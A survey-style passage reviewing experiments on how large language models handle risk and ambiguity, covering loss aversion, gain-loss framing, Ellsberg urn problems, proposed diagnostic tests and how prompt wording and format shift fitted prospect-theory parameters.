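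Other estimates of λ are less consistent. Tak and colleagues found values of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* reports values from 0.01 to 4.00 across seven models, compared with 2.63 for people given the same kind of lotteries. The estimates were exactly 0.01 for two models and exactly 4.00 for GPT-5 mini, and these values look more like limits of the fitting routine than measurements. The prompts also told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, so these two models may not have made the calculation that keeps λ near 1 in other experiments.

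### The same outcome in different words

Framing effects can be large even in models with little loss aversion. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, 600 units are at risk (thousands of dollars for the fund). The safe option saves a third of them for certain, and the risky option saves all or none. Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version with the same facts.

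All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1 chose it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. Llama 4 Maverick, whose lottery choices no formula explained well, chose it 84% and 5% of the time. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, all answered without reasoning first. Students who had read little extra information showed a gap of 19 points, but they saw each topic in only one wording, so their gap may partly reflect differences between the topics.

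Loss wording can also make a model more cautious. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models whether someone should take a consequential step, such as a treatment or an investment. The prompt gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. Switching between the two changed the answer among "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases, but flipped it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. In 92% of the changes, loss wording moved the model from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain".

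Reflection predicts more gambling under loss wording, so it cannot explain this result. The findings may differ because the questions did. Chandramouli and Gernand made a sure loss the alternative to gambling, and a sure loss is unattractive. Zhang and colleagues described only the risky step, and mentioning failure made it sound worse.

### Payne's scenarios

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested how much such effects depend on the story around the choice. The five models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning, all now superseded. They always chose between a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, which all have the same expected value. A point could stand for territory, market share or a lead in a match.

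Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2, from least to most risky, and subtracted the gain version's average score from the loss version's. Prospect theory predicts a positive difference.

| Scenario | Loss version | Gain version | Difference, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship match | 15 points behind, two minutes left | Level, two minutes left | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | A rival state has occupied our land | A chance to strengthen our position | +0.24 to +0.64 |
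| Maritime crisis | A rival controls our waters | A chance to extend our control | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Trade route | We are losing access to routes | A chance to gain influence | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | The firm is losing market share | A chance to expand | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | The industry is in decline | A chance to advance | −0.60 to −0.37 |

In the championship match, the models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when behind and about 1% when level. The career scenario reversed this pattern in all five models. They took the safe job 87% of the time in the loss version and 42% in the gain version. The models with extended reasoning were affected at least as much as the others.

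The two versions describe different situations, so these are not framing effects in the strict sense. The points have equal expected value, but they are not equally useful in both versions. Half a point is useless to a team 15 points behind, so a coach who cares only about winning should try something drastic, whatever their attitude to losses. GPT-4o gave this reason in one of its answers. Likewise, someone in a shrinking industry has a good reason to want a guaranteed job in a stable one.

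Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in mathematical notation, without a story. The starting position was either below the reference point or at it. Both models rated the options equally good, o3 in all 200 answers and GPT-4o in 196 of 200, so the difference between losses and gains disappeared.

Payne concludes that the bias is embedded in the language of the scenarios. The experiment cannot establish this. The prompt defined the value of a change as its size and asked for the action with the highest expected value, so indifference was the only correct answer. The result shows that the two models could do the calculation, but not what they would prefer if the prompt hadn't told them how to value changes.

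A follow-up that required the models to pick one option is more informative, because the calculation did not settle the answer. In all 399 valid answers, the models took the certain half point, whether they started at the reference point or below it. A chooser who seeks risk when behind would have gambled when starting below it. The models' preference for the certain option matches how most models broke ties in Marks and Vollberg's lotteries.

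### A reference point or a familiar story

Payne's results have at least two possible explanations. Models may have learned a humanlike reference point from text, so they take risks when they are behind. Or they may reproduce the attitudes that usually appear in a certain kind of story, such as boldness in a losing team or caution in a worried employee.

The career reversal favours the story explanation, because a general taste for risk when behind should have had the opposite effect. The international crises also favour it, because in the English-language versions the models almost never chose the riskiest option, although its odds were the same as in the championship match. Translating the border dispute into French, with the facts unchanged, moved Gemini's effect from +0.24 to −0.16.

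Variation between stories does not by itself make the models unlike people. Payne cites experiments in which people's framing effects also depended on the subject and on how the participants understood the numbers, so the human reference point may be less general than the formula suggests.

The strongest support for an absorbed reference point comes from Chandramouli and Gernand, who kept the facts fixed and still found the human pattern in all six models. But when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read more about the options before choosing, almost all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario worded as deaths. The models may have recognised this scenario, which closely resembles a famous problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths.

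On balance, the story explanation accounts for more of the evidence. If the models had a fixed reference point and a λ near 2, loss aversion would have shown up in plain lotteries, where they had no story to follow, but it is nearly absent there. The models may still have a weaker reference point that appears only when the wording supplies it.

In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), traders run by language models tended to sell assets that had risen above their purchase price and keep those that had fallen below it, even after allowing for the traders' own price forecasts. The purchase price acted as a reference point, as it does for many human investors. The models could value gains and losses differently, but they could also be following the advice, common in writing about investment, to take profits and wait for losers to recover.

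## Bets with unknown odds

Researchers cannot test for ambiguity aversion using lotteries with stated odds, so they have also given language models versions of Ellsberg's urn problems. Early GPT models tended to answer as most people do. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found that most of the small open-weight models they tested chose the urn with known odds almost every time. But the bets in that study paid out only on red, so a model could have chosen the known urn because it estimated that the other held few red balls, or because it rated the two bets equally and broke the tie in favour of the known urn. The experiments so far do not establish that any current language model is ambiguity-averse.

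### Why a bet on red is not enough

Someone who suspects that the unknown urn is mostly black will bet on red from the known urn, as subjective expected utility allows. A second question, about black, exposes this chooser but not one who is indifferent between the urns. To deal with both, the experimenter can vary the number of winning balls in the known urn and find where the chooser switches to the unknown one. The switching point m is the known chance of winning that is exactly as good as the unknown bet. If the chooser believes that red has probability p, then m is p for a bet on red and 1 − p for a bet on black. Therefore

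m(red) + m(black) = 1

whatever p is. A sum below 1 is evidence of ambiguity aversion, and a sum above 1 is evidence of ambiguity seeking. As in Ellsberg's own argument, the utility function does not matter. Nor does a probability weighting function, because w(m) equals w(p) only when m equals p.

The table applies the test to four choosers, with the switching points in balls out of 100.

| Chooser | Urn chosen for red when the known urn is 50-50 | Switching point for red | Switching point for black | Sum |
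|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the unknown urn holds 30 red balls | Known | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Thinks both colours equally likely, breaks ties towards the known urn | Known | 49.5 | 49.5 | 99 |
| Smooth model with a square-root φ, 25 or 75 red balls equally plausible | Known | 46.7 | 46.7 | 93.4 |
| Maxmin model with the same two possibilities | Known | 25 | 25 | 50 |

All four answer the simple question about red the same way, but only the last two are ambiguity-averse. The second row is one ball short because the known urn changes one ball at a time.

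A quicker test lets participants choose which colour to bet on. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), one urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other holds 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mixture. Participants bet on white, green or yellow. Anyone who follows subjective expected utility must give either green or yellow at least a 50% chance, whatever they believe about the second urn. White has only a 49% chance, so they would not bet on it, and indifference cannot explain a bet on white.

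When people can choose the winning colour, they can toss a coin between green and yellow, as the economist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961. Ellsberg ruled this out by fixing the winning colour. Someone who dislikes unknown odds but thinks of the coin toss should also reject white. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) ran an experiment very close to Ellsberg's, but in a setting where the standard models of ambiguity aversion could not explain a pattern of choices like the one he found. People still chose much as his subjects had. A bet on white is therefore strong evidence against subjective expected utility, but weaker evidence for any particular theory of ambiguity.

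Another safeguard is to ask which colour the chooser would rather bet on within the unknown urn. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), reported that most people are indifferent. This suggests that they consider red and black equally likely. If so, a strict preference for the known urn cannot come from a belief that red is less likely than black in the unknown one.

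Asking a model how likely red is may not reveal the belief behind its bets. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on investment choices with irrelevant contextual cues. The cues changed the models' recommendations, but the models' probability estimates stayed close to the correct ones. A model might likewise say that red has a 50% chance and still bet as if the chance were lower.

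### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The first results are for models that are now obsolete. In *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, GPT-4 passed both of Allais's problems but failed Ellsberg's until the prompt included high-level normative principles.

An expected-value maximiser could produce the same combination of passes and failures. In Allais's problems, the expected values differ, so it picks the bet with the higher one. In Ellsberg's three-colour problem, if it assumes that black and yellow are equally common, both bets in the first question have a one-third chance of winning, and both bets in the second have a two-thirds chance. If it breaks both ties in favour of the bet with known odds, its answers match those of an ambiguity-averse person.

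GPT-4 also differs from people in how it responds to the principles. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Daniel Chen, 2024) cites a 1974 study in which 80% of participants still showed ambiguity aversion after receiving advice about the paradox. GPT-4's original answers were evidently easier to change. It may have had no underlying preference, or it may have treated the principles as instructions.

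Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2023), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter to managers. They tested ambiguity aversion with Ellsberg's pair of three-colour questions and two business versions with the same structure. In one, a fruit importer knows that exactly one of three fruits will become popular. Mangosteen has a one-third chance, while durian and rambutan share the other two thirds in unknown proportions. The importer first chooses either mangosteen or durian, then chooses either mangosteen and rambutan or durian and rambutan.

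The second question matters because a model may choose mangosteen in the first simply because it assigns durian a lower probability. Suppose it gives durian a chance of one quarter, which leaves five twelfths for rambutan. It will then choose mangosteen in the first question and mangosteen with rambutan in the second, because that pair has a three-quarters chance and durian with rambutan has two thirds. No single assignment of probabilities fits choosing mangosteen first and then durian with rambutan, unless the model was indifferent both times.

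*AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, lists ambiguity aversion among the biases the models shared with people. This result is better evidence than a bet on red alone, because pessimism about one colour or one fruit cannot produce the pattern. But each question offered only two answers, so a model with no preference still had to choose one. The questions about coloured balls also used Ellsberg's exact numbers, which made them easy to recognise.

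*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) also includes an Ellsberg question in a wider set of bias tests. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* replaces stated probabilities with words such as "maybe", which are vague in a different way from an urn whose contents are unknown.

### Nearly unanimous choices in small open models

Tak and colleagues included an urn test in the study that also examined the axioms of expected utility. In a typical prompt, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls. The unknown urn held 50 red and black balls, and the prompt said their ratio was unspecified. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid $30, and drawing a black ball paid nothing. They varied the prize, the wording and the order of the urns, and measured how often each model chose the known urn.

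Most models chose the urn with known odds nearly every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. The conversational version of Olmo 3 7B chose it about half the time. That model was mostly choosing by the order in which the urns appeared, and because the order was random, its choices looked neutral toward ambiguity.

Because every bet paid on red, the experiment cannot distinguish between the four choosers in the earlier table. The high shares are also weak evidence of how strongly the models preferred the known urn. Tak and colleagues always took each model's most likely reply, so even a slight preference would produce a score of 100% if it appeared in every prompt. The score measures how reliably the preference persists across changes in wording, order and stakes, not how much the model would give up to avoid the unknown urn.

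The gap between models and people may also be smaller than it looks. In Sozzo's survey, 79% of people chose the known urn for both colours, and 8% chose it for one colour but not the other. If the survey had asked about only one colour, between 79% and 87% would have chosen the known urn.

Tie-breaking is a good explanation for at least one model's preference for the known urn. When Qwen3 4B reasoned before answering, its choices in Tak and colleagues' ordinary gambles followed expected value closely. If it assumed that red and black were equally likely in the unknown urn, every urn question was a tie in expected value. If it also broke ties in favour of the safe option, as several models did in Marks and Vollberg's experiments, it would choose the known urn every time, even if it would not give up any money to avoid unknown odds.

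The explanation works less well for models that answered without reasoning. Expected value often had little effect on their choices, so a tie should have had little effect too. If such a model still chose the known urn almost every time, the cause was probably the contrast between the words "known" and "unknown", or the familiarity of the problem.

Tak and colleagues also tested whether sadness changes the models' choices, because some studies have found that it makes people less averse to ambiguity. Telling Qwen3 4B to act sad slightly increased its preference for the known urn. Adding a sadness signal to its internal activations reduced the preference, most of all at high stakes, and also moved the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B towards neutrality. Qwen3 8B behaved erratically. These shifts are hard to interpret because any disturbance that makes answers more random will pull a share near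 100% towards 50%. Distinguishing a change of attitude from added noise would require the switching points.

### Helzner's argument

Some experiments use Ellsberg's urns without testing for ambiguity aversion. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) set out to measure how closely an agent's choices follow subjective expected utility when nobody knows the agent's beliefs or utilities. The method uses the softmax rule with expected utilities in place of logits, so the agent picks option r with probability proportional to exp(αη_r), where η_r is the option's expected utility under the agent's own beliefs. The sensitivity α corresponds to 1/τ. The agent chooses at random when α = 0 and almost always takes the best option when α is large.

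The choice probabilities depend only on the products α(η_r − η_s). Beliefs and utilities affect them only through η, so different combinations of the two can give the same probabilities. For example, if a gamble pays $2 or nothing and the utility of nothing is set to zero, a believed chance of 0.5 of winning and a utility of 0.6 for the $2 give η = 0.3. A chance of 0.4 and a utility of 0.75 give the same η. In simulations with realistic numbers of choices, Helzner could estimate α precisely but learned little about beliefs and utilities separately. Adding gambles with stated odds narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1% compared with adding the same number of choices of the original kind, even though utilities can be inferred from such gambles without knowing the beliefs.

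*From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) illustrates the method with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model sorted insurance claims and chose among urn gambles at five temperature settings. The 30 gambles paid between $0 and $3. Eight descriptions gave the exact number of balls of every colour. Twelve gave limits, such as at least 15 black balls among 60, and the other ten gave the number for one colour and left the rest as an unknown mixture. Each model faced 100 problems in three different orders at each temperature, making 1,500 choices.

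α changed systematically with temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task. With insurance claims, for example, GPT-4o's α fell clearly as the temperature rose, while Claude's showed no comparable pattern.

Helzner says that the urn study does not test ambiguity aversion. The formula assigns a single probability to every event, including those in the unknown mixtures, and the main analysis pools all 30 gambles. If a model treats gambles with unknown odds differently, α will reflect that difference together with everything else that affects the model's choices.

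Ambiguity aversion would lower the value an agent gives to a bet with unknown odds. Suppose utility is linear, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and a bet pays $3 on black. With even beliefs about the mixture, the bet is worth $1.00. An ambiguity-averse agent treats it as worth $0.60, so in 90% of trials it picks a gamble with known odds worth $0.80 instead. When all the odds are known, the same agent picks the better of two gambles 20 cents apart equally often.

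An analyst who estimates beliefs from the choices can fit this behaviour perfectly. The analyst will infer that the agent thinks black has a 20% chance, since 0.20 × $3 = $0.60, and that α is about 11 per dollar, and so will mistake ambiguity aversion for pessimism. An analyst who instead fixes the chance of black at one third will conclude that the agent took the worse option in 90% of the trials with unknown odds. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, the agent appears to choose the better option exactly half the time, so this analyst will estimate α as zero and treat the ambiguity aversion as noise.

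Bets on yellow from the same urn would reveal the pessimistic reading, provided the analyst required the chances of black and yellow to add up to two thirds. In Helzner's study, each model instead first wrote an assessment of every gamble, software converted that text into 32 numbers, and the method estimated beliefs from those numbers. A pessimistic assessment of one gamble does not limit the assessment of another in this way.

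Helzner also warns against treating the usual pattern as a bias, and Ellsberg did not treat it as one. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people facing the unknown urn may not have a complete ranking of the bets. Adding a dollar to the prize of each bet in turn would help distinguish an incomplete ranking from indifference and ambiguity aversion. An indifferent chooser always takes the bet with the extra dollar, a strongly ambiguity-averse one keeps choosing the known urn, and someone who cannot compare the bets may not be swayed by the dollar, whichever bet it is added to.

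### What people are avoiding

The human pattern that researchers compare models with has no settled explanation. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, designed a bet in which unknown odds can only help. The participant draws two balls from an urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and wins $3 if the colours match. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

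p² + (1 − p)²

which is 50% for an evenly mixed urn and higher for any other. With 60 red balls out of 100, for example, it is 52%. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good as a 50-50 urn, whatever it contains.

In an online sample of 708 Americans, 54.9% nevertheless valued a single draw from the 50-50 urn, where they could choose the winning colour, more highly than the two-ball bet on the unknown urn. The average values were $1.18 and $1.01. Part of this gap reflects a general dislike of two-ball bets. When both bets involved two balls, 44.6% still valued the 50-50 urn more highly, and the average gap fell to about 9 cents.

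Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason participants were averse to the unknown urn. One group of 179 people also valued the two-ball bet when the urn held 40 to 60, 60 to 100, or 95 to 100 red balls. Of these, 147 ranked the three bets correctly, allowing for ties. Seeing the examples did not make the group less averse to the unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule out that some participants imagined a freshly mixed urn for the second draw, but even then the chance of winning would be at least 50%.

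The standard theories do not predict this behaviour. A maxmin chooser who considers every possible mixture judges the unknown urn by its worst case, an even mixture, and so is indifferent between the two-ball bets. Jabarian and Lazarus suggest that people dislike the mere presence of ambiguity, perhaps because it makes a bet complicated. The aversion had a correlation of 0.95 with a dislike of bets on an urn filled by a known lottery. The odds of such a bet can be calculated, but this takes an extra step.

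Suspicion may also explain why people avoid the unknown urn. In most Ellsberg experiments, the experimenter could know what is in it, and it is often sensible to avoid betting against someone who knows more. Daniel Chen removed this disadvantage by letting the participants create the uncertainty themselves. In 16 sessions with 418 people in Zurich, everyone sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to the others. They could then bet on a coin toss or on which symbol the others had sent more often. Bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin in 14 sessions. Participants also preferred the unknown odds in a further experiment, where one symbol was drawn at random from those sent and a correct bet paid €4.

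Beliefs about what the others sent could explain this reversal without any liking for ambiguity. Someone who thinks that 60% of the others sent a heart has a good reason to bet on the heart rather than on a coin toss, and participants in the paid experiment did tend to bet on the symbol they believed was more common. Daniel Chen accepts that such beliefs could have outweighed a small amount of ambiguity aversion. However, people usually avoid an ordinary unknown urn even when they can bet on whichever colour they think is more common, so the change in who controlled the contents probably made a difference.

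Other experiments differ in how much ambiguity aversion they find. Daniel Chen cites one in which fellow participants filled the urn and ambiguity aversion disappeared. In another, balls bounced through an irregular box that volunteers had built without knowing its purpose, and most participants remained ambiguity-averse. The paper *Ever since Ellsberg* found that individual choices were as consistent with expected utility under unknown odds as under known odds, but that other theories had more room to improve on expected utility when the odds were unknown. These results varied considerably from person to person.

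A model may choose the known urn because it treats the other bet as possibly rigged, as a wary person would. A prompt that pays only on red and leaves the mixture unspecified resembles a bet with someone who could have left out the red balls. The experimenter could remove this reason by letting the model choose the winning colour after someone has sealed the urn.

### An attitude or a remembered answer

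A model could also choose the urn with known odds because it has memorised the usual answer to Ellsberg's problem. Tak and colleagues changed the number of balls from 100 to 50 and the prize to $30, but the problem is still easy to recognise. A memorised answer would explain why the choice hardly varies.

The best way to tell whether a language model really dislikes unknown odds or is repeating a remembered answer is to change the problem so that the two would lead to different choices.

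| Change to the two-urn problem | Moderately ambiguity-averse chooser | Chooser who only breaks ties towards known odds | Chooser who repeats the textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known urn has 49 winning balls instead of 50 | Known urn | Unknown urn | Known urn |
| The known urn has only 10 winning balls | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Known urn |
| The bet pays on red, and the unknown urn holds between 60 and 100 red balls | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Known urn |
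| The 50-50 odds stay the same, but the story is new and has no urns | Option with known odds | Option with known odds | No regular preference |

The third change is the most useful because it has a clear right answer. The exact odds are still unknown, but they are always better than 50%, so even a maxmin chooser takes the unknown urn. If a model refuses it, no standard theory of ambiguity aversion can explain the choice. The second change is less decisive, because an extreme maxmin chooser who thinks the unknown urn might have no winning balls would still prefer an urn with ten.

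The two-ball bet would be a harder version of the same check. Jabarian and Lazarus published it in 2023, so it may be in recent models' training data, but it is much less famous than Ellsberg's original. A model that works out the formula should choose the unknown urn or be indifferent. A preference for the 50-50 urn would suggest that the model is reacting to the description rather than the odds, although many people do the same.

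To show ambiguity aversion, a model would have to pass the third test and still have switching points that add up to clearly less than 1 for both familiar and new stories. The experimenter should also repeat each question at a temperature above zero, in both orders and with "no preference" as a possible answer.

Such a test would also need human answers to unfamiliar problems, since people's answers about the original urns may also reflect familiarity. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) provides 4,486 decisions by 246 adults, in a laboratory and online, about urns with known or partly specified contents. The online participants also rated how uncertain each situation seemed. Giving models the same tasks would allow a direct comparison with people on problems that few models are likely to have memorised.

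## What rewording, reordering and format do to the results

A decision maker with stable risk preferences should make the same choice however a gamble is described. Researchers have tested this in language models by reversing the order of the options, listing past payoffs instead of probabilities, and writing "highly likely" instead of a number. Frontier reasoning models mostly kept choosing the option with the higher expected value. Conversational models often changed their choices, which also changed the fitted λ and w(p), so each estimate for these models applies only to the model and kind of prompt it came from.

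### Twenty models, 360 people and three pairs of gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* is the largest comparison. Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 paid participants in the United States. Seven of the models were widely used ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, seven were open-weight models, and six were earlier training stages of Olmo 3, so the sample contains fewer than 20 independent models. The newest models date from late 2025, and the frontier models of 2026 need separate tests.

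The study used three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values | Expected-value choice, gains | Expected-value choice, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

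This makes six questions with stated odds. Ge and colleagues also presented each gamble as a history, a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random with the same odds. They made four histories of each length for each gamble, which adds 6 × 8 = 48 questions. Each of the 54 questions appeared in both orders and with three instructions: answer only, add one sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered all 54 × 2 × 3 = 324 resulting questions ten times at temperature 1.

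Ge and colleagues recorded how often each model chose a given option in each question, then correlated these shares with those of other models, of people and of a hypothetical expected-value maximiser. The seven widely used models fell into two clusters. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, correlated with the expected-value maximiser at 0.86 to 1, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with it below 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within a cluster but typically about 0.6 or less across clusters. The open-weight models split the same way, which Ge and colleagues attribute mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

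The seven conversational models were not much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. People's correlation with the expected-value maximiser was only 0.14, but it would probably be higher for ordinary gambles, because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models, and people were closer to the reasoning models. Changing the prompt's opening words, such as "Here are" for "You will be provided with", did not change how the models clustered. Across the eight models in that check, the average correlation was 0.91 between reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning and a conversational model.

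Asking for an explanation also changed the choices. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually moved conversational models towards expected value, and asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from expected value with either request. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models. The prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation. If a model wrote them in that order, it chose before it explained, so the wording of the request, rather than the explanation, changed its choice.

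Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain-loss framing, but their test concerns reflection rather than framing, because winning 100 and losing 100 are different outcomes. They count a model as consistent if it picks A for gains as often as it picks B for losses. An expected-value maximiser and someone who always avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses would both get a perfect score. A cautious chooser who takes the certain 3,500 in both the gain and loss versions scores zero on that pair, although ordinary risk aversion explains both choices.

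Framing can affect reasoning models even when the outcome is the same. In the advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, switching from gain to loss wording changed the advice of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 33% of cases each. It changed GPT-4o mini's advice in 63% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that stayed close to expected value in the lotteries. The lotteries provided all the information needed to calculate an answer, while most of the advice questions did not specify how much the person valued each outcome.

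### Stated odds and payoff histories

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience than when someone tells them the odds. Ge and colleagues call their version of this effect the description-history gap, because the models read a finished list of payoffs instead of drawing them one at a time.

When given histories, all seven widely used models moved away from maximising expected value. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open-weight reasoning models also shifted a lot, so training a model to reason did not reliably prevent the shift. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected value.

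Chance alone can produce part of such a gap. A list of 20 payoffs from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning contains no win 12% of the time. In the first pair, the expected values are so close that the worse gamble has the higher average in nearly half of all 20-payoff histories, and a chooser who averages the lists perfectly would then switch to it. Ge and colleagues presumably allowed for this, because GPT-5.1 could hardly have stayed so close to the benchmark unless the benchmark was based on the payoffs shown.

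Conversational models may depart from expected value partly because they are bad at averaging a list without working through it, but that is probably not the only reason. The widely used ones came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20, even though a longer list is harder to add up. This result also counts against the idea that the histories were too long for the models to process.

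Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to see whether one theory could describe both kinds of choice. Its parameters are an exponent σ for the value of money, the weighting parameter γ and two measures of decisiveness, one for gains and one for losses. The last two columns give the correlation between the fitted theory's predictions and the actual choices.

| Chooser | γ, stated odds | γ, histories | Fit, stated odds | Fit, histories |
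|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The formula predicts the reasoning models well in both formats. It fits three of the four conversational models much worse with histories, as it does for people. It fits GPT-4.1 poorly in both formats, and that model's weighting curve changes from an S to an inverse S.

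Even where the fit is excellent, the values of γ for stated odds mean little. GPT-5.1's estimate of 0.81 implies an inverse-S curve, but the published 95% interval, 1.14 to 1.22, excludes that estimate and implies an S-shaped curve. Six questions are too few to distinguish the two shapes. The next table gives the value of option A divided by the value of option B. For gains, a ratio above 1 means the chooser prefers A.

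| Parameters | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, γ = 1 (expected value) | 1.011 | 1.143 | 0.875 |
| σ = 0.87, γ = 0.81 (inverse S) | 1.013 | 1.005 | 0.964 |
| σ = 1.33, γ = 1.16 (S-shaped) | 1.019 | 1.325 | 0.918 |

All three choosers pick A, A and B for gains and B, B and A for losses. If a model follows expected value exactly, its choices will therefore fit an undistorted curve and two opposite distorted curves equally well.

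The estimates for people also depend on the formula. One formula gives σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.79, similar to the models' estimates. When Ge and colleagues fitted the standard formula, which includes λ, to the same answers, they got σ = 0.04, γ = 0.13 and λ = 66, with the same average error. They advise treating the parameters cautiously and relying on the broad contrast between the clusters, which does not depend on any formula.

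### Odds in words

Outside the laboratory, people usually describe chances in words. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Rui Wang and colleagues tested whether prospect theory still describes a model's choices when phrases such as "highly likely" replace numerical probabilities. They used 35 pairs of lotteries from an economics study of households in Vietnam and sampled each model's choice 256 times per pair.

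Wang and colleagues began with numerical odds. They accepted a fit if the predicted share of choices was off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and if McFadden's pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. This second measure compares the log-likelihood of the theory with that of a coin toss:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the theory) / (log-likelihood of a coin toss)

Five of the seven models passed, but the standard is low. If a model chose one option 70% of the time whatever the payoffs, a formula that always predicted 70% would have a pseudo-R² of 0.12. The highest value Wang and colleagues found with numerical odds was 0.225.

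They next measured what each expression was worth to each model. The model chose between a stated chance of $100 and, for example, a "likely" chance of $100. The word's value was the stated chance at which the model picked each option half the time. Finally, they put words with suitable values into the original lotteries and re-estimated the parameters for five open-weight models, all from 2024. The table compares numerical odds with words in both options.

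| Model | λ, numbers | λ, words | γ, numbers | γ, words | Acceptable fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.48 | Only with words |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.33 | Both |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.99 | Only with numbers |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 1.74 | Only with words |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 1.82 | 0.87 | 0.66 | Only with numbers |

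When the format changed, three models' probability weighting curves went from inverse-S to S-shaped. For most models, the value exponent, which sets the curvature over money, changed less than loss aversion or probability weighting. Only Mistral 7B met the standard for fit in both formats.

The result also depended on which option contained the words. Qwen2.5 32B had a λ of 0.95, meaning no loss aversion, when only the safer option of every lottery contained words. When only the riskier option did, its λ was 2.01, about the usual figure for people, although the formula then predicted its choices too inaccurately to meet the standard.

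These shifts do not prove that the models' attitudes changed, because the verbal lotteries did not always match the numerical ones. In the published list of replacements for Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced a 10% chance. That model had put the phrase at 46%, or 32% after Wang and colleagues scaled the two chances in the lottery to add up to 100%. They fitted the formula using the scaled values to account for this mismatch, but any error in those values would appear as a change in λ or γ.

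There is good reason to doubt the values, because this method counts a model's avoidance of vague odds as part of a word's meaning. A model that avoids vague odds will choose a lower stated chance of winning instead. GPT-5 mini, for example, usually preferred a stated 5% chance of $100 to a "possible" win, while people read "possible" as about 60%. A word's value may also change with the subject. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they believed to be true.

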